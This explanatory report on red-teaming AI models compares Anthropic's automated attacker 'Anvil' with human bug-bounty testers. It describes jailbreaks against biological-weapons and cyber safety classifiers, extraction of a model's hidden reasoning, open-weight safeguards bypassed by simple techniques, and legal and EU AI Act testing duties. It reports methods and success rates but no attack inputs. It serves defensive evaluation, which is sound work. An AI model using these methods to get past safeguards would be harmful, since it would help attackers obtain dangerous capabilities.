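A count of passes alone would not show the large differences in how much information each jailbreak extracted. On one question, the answers that passed averaged 6.0 points, compared with 9.6 for a version of the model without refusals. On another, they averaged 4.8, slightly more than that version's 4.4. Anthropic thinks many answers scored lower than that version's because participants moved on once they had passed.

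Feedback from a grader can also help the attacker. Participants needed at least 40 rounds of feedback on the sixth of the challenge's eight questions. Contests that provide this feedback may therefore overstate what an attacker could do without it.

### Disclosure and legal protection

Testers usually report a flaw privately and give the owner time to repair it before they publish. For AI models, repair times vary a lot. Anthropic's safeguards report estimates that adjusting a classifier can often take 1 to 10 days, while a fundamental weakness may take weeks or months. Anthropic's response depends partly on whether the jailbreak is already public and how much the repair would inconvenience legitimate users.

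An attack on one model sometimes works on others, so a tester who reports it to only one developer may leave other developers exposed. But publishing the exact input would let anyone reuse it. A reasonable compromise is to publish the type of attack, the conditions and the success rate, but not the input. Nondisclosure agreements can prevent even that, and the public then has to rely on the company's account.

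Disclosure also matters to outsiders harmed by a test. Anthropic identified the three incidents involving Claude on 24 July 2026, although the earliest had happened in April. It began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July, while still trying to reach one of them. It withheld most of the records to protect the organisations.

Written permission is also a tester's main legal protection. In many countries, breaking into a computer system without permission is a crime even if the intruder means well. Some companies publish a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules. This promise can't cover other people's systems or prevent a public prosecutor from bringing charges.

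Some tests are legally risky even with the owner's permission, because the output may be illegal. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), for example, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material under certain conditions. According to a recital (an introductory passage that explains the law), the ban should not prevent legitimate red-teaming to check compliance. This applies only where national law provides a suitable defence, so it isn't general protection for testers.

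### Is anyone legally required to test?

The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", whose capabilities could seriously affect the EU market, public health, safety or fundamental rights on a large scale. Under *Article 55*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers must evaluate these models by up-to-date standard methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". According to the accompanying explanation in *Recital 114*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, providers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market".

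The European Commission's *Article 53* places a lighter duty on providers of other general-purpose models. They must document how they tested the model and what they found, and give these records to the authorities on request. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

The duties took effect in August 2025. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their availability and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

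The model's provider has the duty to attack it, so the company that only uses the office assistant probably has no such duty under these rules. That could change with the assistant's job, because the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts job applications among high-risk uses, which have their own rules. From 2 December 2027, some organisations that use high-risk systems will first have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), which is different from testing a system's security.

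Enforcement of the Act has so far consisted mainly of asking companies questions. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed. That month, several AI policy groups and researchers complained in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including the results of evaluations.

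## Do automated red teams find more than human testers?

In an October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, human testers together succeeded on 100% of the tests that both people and automated search had attempted, while automated search succeeded on 69%. A year later, Anthropic reported that Anvil, an automated system built on its Claude models, had matched or beaten the best human submission on every question in a series of bug bounties. Anvil also found more severe jailbreaks and found them much faster. But people found types of attack that Anvil missed, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

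### When people were ahead

The 100% figure pools all the contestants' results, which favours a large group. If 100 people attack the same defence and each has an independent 5% chance of breaking it, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one succeeds, even though a typical contestant fails. The comparison therefore shows that the group as a whole found more than a single automated search did, but not that the average person did.

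The gap had looked even wider a year earlier. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the data company Scale AI, tested how well people could attack defended models over several turns of conversation. They succeeded on more than 70% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, while automated attacks had reported success rates in the single digits against the same defences. Some of the difference came from the format, because the automated attacks had only one message. Newer automated attacks can also use several turns.

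### How Anvil works

Anvil runs many separate Claude sessions in parallel to attack a target model and its safety classifiers. Each session uses the response to one request to choose the next. Researchers can supply some starting ideas. Earlier systems such as TAP follow a fixed routine of writing, grading and discarding prompts, whereas Anvil leaves most of the planning to Claude. These details come from *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site 智东西 about Anthropic's technical post of November 2026.

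Anthropic built the system mainly to save time. A developer may have only hours or days to test a model before release, while attackers can spend weeks or months on it afterwards. Human testing had also become slow. In one bounty on the biological weapons classifiers, participants spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a high-severity jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others.

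In February 2026, Anthropic publicly set a goal of matching the collective results of all its bounty participants by January 2027. It had expressed only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, but *Previous goals*, its archive of such commitments, records that it met this one on 6 October.

### Anvil against the bounty participants

The main comparison used eight questions from bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September 2026, and three generations of the classifiers that protect Claude in normal service, giving 24 pairs of question and classifier. For each pair, Anthropic compared the best human submission with Anvil's best jailbreak. Anvil's was more severe in 23 pairs and equally severe in the other. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties.

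Luck is an unlikely explanation. The 24 pairs aren't independent, because a jailbreak that beats one generation of classifier may also beat the next. But even if only the eight questions count, and each side had an equal chance on each, Anvil would have a 1 in 256 chance of winning all eight.

A side that makes more attempts will tend to have a better best result. That doesn't fully explain Anvil's results, because 智东西 reports that Anvil's jailbreaks were more severe on average for the same number of requests. Anthropic also compared three universal jailbreaks from Anvil with the two best candidates from human testers in the latest bounty, and Anvil's were more severe both on average and in the worst case.

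Anthropic ran two further comparisons with outside experts. One tested whether an attacker could get a protected model to carry out a complete cyberattack in a simulated environment. The other tested whether an attacker could make a model reveal the hidden reasoning it produces before it answers.

| Comparison | People | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons: pairs with the more severe jailbreak | 0 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
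| Cyberattacks: pairs of task and model broken | 2 of the 22 tried | 24 of 24 |
| Hidden reasoning: requests before the first substantial leak | about 102,200 | 435 |

The experts' cyberattack score depends on what counts as success. They reported breaking 11 pairs, but in nine of them they used a second model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run some of the attack code. Anthropic counted only attacks in which the protected model did every step, which is a sensible way to measure what its safeguards prevent. A real attacker could also use a second model, though, so the original 11 may be a better measure of the danger. Anvil scored much higher than the experts by either count, and took between half an hour and three and a half hours to break each pair.

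In the hidden-reasoning result, which looks the most dramatic, Anvil needed only 1/235 as many requests as the experts. The experts sent their 102,200 requests in about 27 hours, or roughly one a second, so they must have used scripts. The comparison was therefore between Claude agents and people with simpler automation. Scripts can send large numbers of nearly identical requests with little effort, so a high request count doesn't necessarily mean much effort was wasted. The first success is also a single event that depends partly on chance.

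A count of tasks is more reliable. Anvil succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks within the number of requests the experts needed for their first leak. The worst leaks each side found were about equally serious, so Anvil's advantage in this area was speed and coverage.

### How much safeguards raise the cost of an attack

Anvil can also measure how much work a safeguard adds for an attacker. Anthropic ran it on cyberattack tasks with the target's safeguards off and then on. Most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages without safeguards and 1,000 to 10,000 with them. The largest increase was 28-fold, so an attack that costs $10 in messages without safeguards would cost up to $280 with them, which might deter a petty criminal but not a government.

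The safeguards slowed the attacks but did not stop them. Anvil got a protected Claude Opus 5 to complete the great majority of the tasks. On the hardest set, which involves old flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Anvil needed an average of about 2,800 messages per task.

Message counts also leave out the risk that a real attacker who sends thousands of suspicious messages will be caught and banned. Anthropic plans to have a system by January 2027 that investigates patterns across many users and conversations with little or no human help. The company also warns that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

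As Anthropic improved one set of classifiers, it measured the effect on hidden-reasoning extraction in three ways. A static test replayed stored attacks. An adaptive test let Anvil adjust its attacks and counted the requests it had sent by the time half its sessions had produced a substantial leak. The third measure was the success rate of extraction attempts in real customer traffic.

| Measure | Before | After |
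|---|---|---|
| Static: stored attacks that the classifiers missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Adaptive: requests needed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Adaptive: requests needed, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Real traffic: success rate, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Real traffic: success rate, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

All three measures improved, but by very different amounts. On the static test, the share of missed attacks fell by a factor of nearly 80, which suggests that Anthropic had almost solved the problem. But the new classifiers were only three to three and a half times as hard for Anvil to beat.

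The adaptive figures measure how many requests an attack takes, not how often it succeeds, so they can't be compared directly with the other two measures. If an attacker can send 10,000 requests per model, the new classifiers still let half the sessions through on both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. If the attacker can send only 3,000, the old classifiers would have let at least half through on both models, but the new ones wouldn't on either. The value of a threefold increase in the requests needed therefore depends on how many requests the developer's attackers can send.

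Real traffic is the most relevant measure but the hardest to interpret. Anthropic improved other protections over the same period, so it doesn't credit Anvil with the whole fall in attackers' success rate. It reports only that success rates in real traffic fell as results against Anvil improved. The attackers may have changed too. If the most skilled ones gave up or moved to another company's model, the success rate would fall even if the classifiers stayed the same. To isolate the effect of one update, Anthropic would have to apply it to a random part of the traffic and compare the results with the rest.

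The 0% for Fable 5.1 also means little without the number of attempts.

A defence that developers improve with Anvil may also become better at stopping Anvil than at stopping other attackers. A common precaution is to hold back some tests. Skye and Eam (2026) did this in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, an experiment inspired by Anvil. They asked an AI agent to restore safety training that had been removed from a small model. The agent could check its progress on 338 questions any number of times, but Skye and Eam held back another 337 until it had chosen its final version. For a classifier, the equivalent would be a final test by an attacker that was not used to develop it.

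Anthropic uses a faster version of the adaptive test for routine work. It keeps a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with an approach that has worked before. The faster test takes three hours instead of about a day and still ranks the classifier versions in the same order. Because it starts from known approaches, it is closer to a static test and can't fully replace a fresh search.

### Safeguards on the attacking model

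An outsider building something like Anvil would need a model that will carry out attacks. When Anthropic switched on the safeguards for the Claude model that runs Anvil, the safeguards blocked up to 97% of sessions, with 85% stopped at the first request. This fits Zico Kolter's complaint that frontier models make extremely bad red-teamers. It also means developers, who can turn off their own safeguards, have a large advantage over both independent testers and criminals.

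Attackers can look for a less restricted model instead. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work at Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but anyone can download the model and check the results.

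An attacker who used GLM-5.3 might still do worse than Anvil. Anthropic found that Anvil generally broke more safeguards when it ran on a stronger Claude model, and Hofer and colleagues saw a similar difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini as attackers. GLM-5.3 is also strong at writing software exploits, but that skill may not carry over to jailbreaking. Safeguards on the best models therefore probably delay automated attacks, but only until open models are good enough at jailbreaking.

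Fasano and colleagues also tried the same simple techniques on protected Claude models, and none succeeded. Six weeks later, Anthropic reported that Anvil broke protected Claude models on all 24 pairs in one of its cyberattack tests. The findings are compatible because Fasano and colleagues used simple attacks, while Anvil is a persistent attacker that learns from each reply.

### Automated red teams elsewhere

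OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker to find prompt injections against the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. In December 2025, the company reported that this attacker had found strategies that were absent from its human red-teaming and from outside reports. That supports the idea that automated testers can find new strategies, but it doesn't show whether they find more than human testers.

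UK AISI, which has no product to promote, believes its Boundary Point Jailbreaking was the first automated attack to beat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. This result makes Anthropic's claims about automation more believable, although it didn't directly compare the attack with human testers.

### Was the comparison fair?

Anthropic set the goal, built the system, chose the test and judged the result. Its incentives were mixed, because a win for Anvil completed a public goal but also revealed that Anthropic's own classifiers could be beaten within two days. A company that only wanted to look good would probably have chosen a less embarrassing result. Still, no one can rule out choices that favoured Anvil until an outside group repeats the comparison.

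The automated and human testers may not have had the same information. Anthropic compared Anvil with its previous best automated system, which had no tool for reading the classifiers' scores and fewer ways to explore complex attacks. With similar budgets, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cyberattack tasks and the older system completed 75. Better access to scores could explain part of that difference. Government testers also had direct access to scores in 2025, and Anthropic said then that this had helped them find flaws faster. An ordinary attacker sees only whether a message gets through, so Anvil's speed may overstate what an outsider could achieve with the same model.

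Elapsed time is also a poor measure of effort when one side can run many sessions at once. If Anvil ran 50 sessions in parallel for 48 hours, it did 2,400 hours of work, more than five times the 430 hours people spent in the bounty on the biological weapons classifiers. The 48 hours matter more to a developer with a release date, but total work matters more when judging skill.

Severity is harder to measure than speed. Anthropic says there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is. If a model grades severity, its errors can favour the side that submits more attempts. Suppose every jailbreak is equally severe, but the grader's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, the highest of 10 grades will be too high by about 0.15, and the highest of 100 by about 0.25. The side with 100 attempts then appears to win by about 0.1. Experts could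 remove most of this error by checking the winning jailbreaks by hand.

### Attacks that only people found

Anthropic also compared the variety of the attacks. It sampled records from the bounty participants and from Anvil, and had Claude describe the attacks and sort them into 54 strategies. Both used 30 of these, the participants alone used another 18, and Anvil alone used another six. The participants therefore covered 89% of the strategies and Anvil 67%.

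Anvil's average score was higher than the human testers' on 21 of the 30 strategies that both used. The median score was 0.65 for the six strategies that only Anvil used and 0.38 for those that only people used, though six is too few for a precise comparison. A developer who relied on Anvil alone would have missed a third of the strategies, but many of those were less effective, at least when people used them.

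The counts are approximate because Claude decided where one strategy ended and the next began, and a different model might have found 40 strategies or 70. Sampling can also make a rare strategy look absent. If Anvil used a strategy in 1% of its sessions, a sample of 100 Anvil sessions would have a 37% chance of missing it.

Even so, it makes sense that people would find a wider range of weaknesses. Hundreds of participants with different backgrounds have taken part in Anthropic's bounties, while every Anvil session runs on Claude and may miss the same weaknesses. Adding other companies' models to an automated red team might provide some of the variety that people now contribute, since different attacker models found different weaknesses in Jain and colleagues' battles.

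For now, a developer has good reason to keep paying human testers, even if those testers rarely find the most severe jailbreak. Anvil accepts starting ideas from researchers, so once someone discovers a new type of attack, Anvil can try it against every later version of the classifiers.
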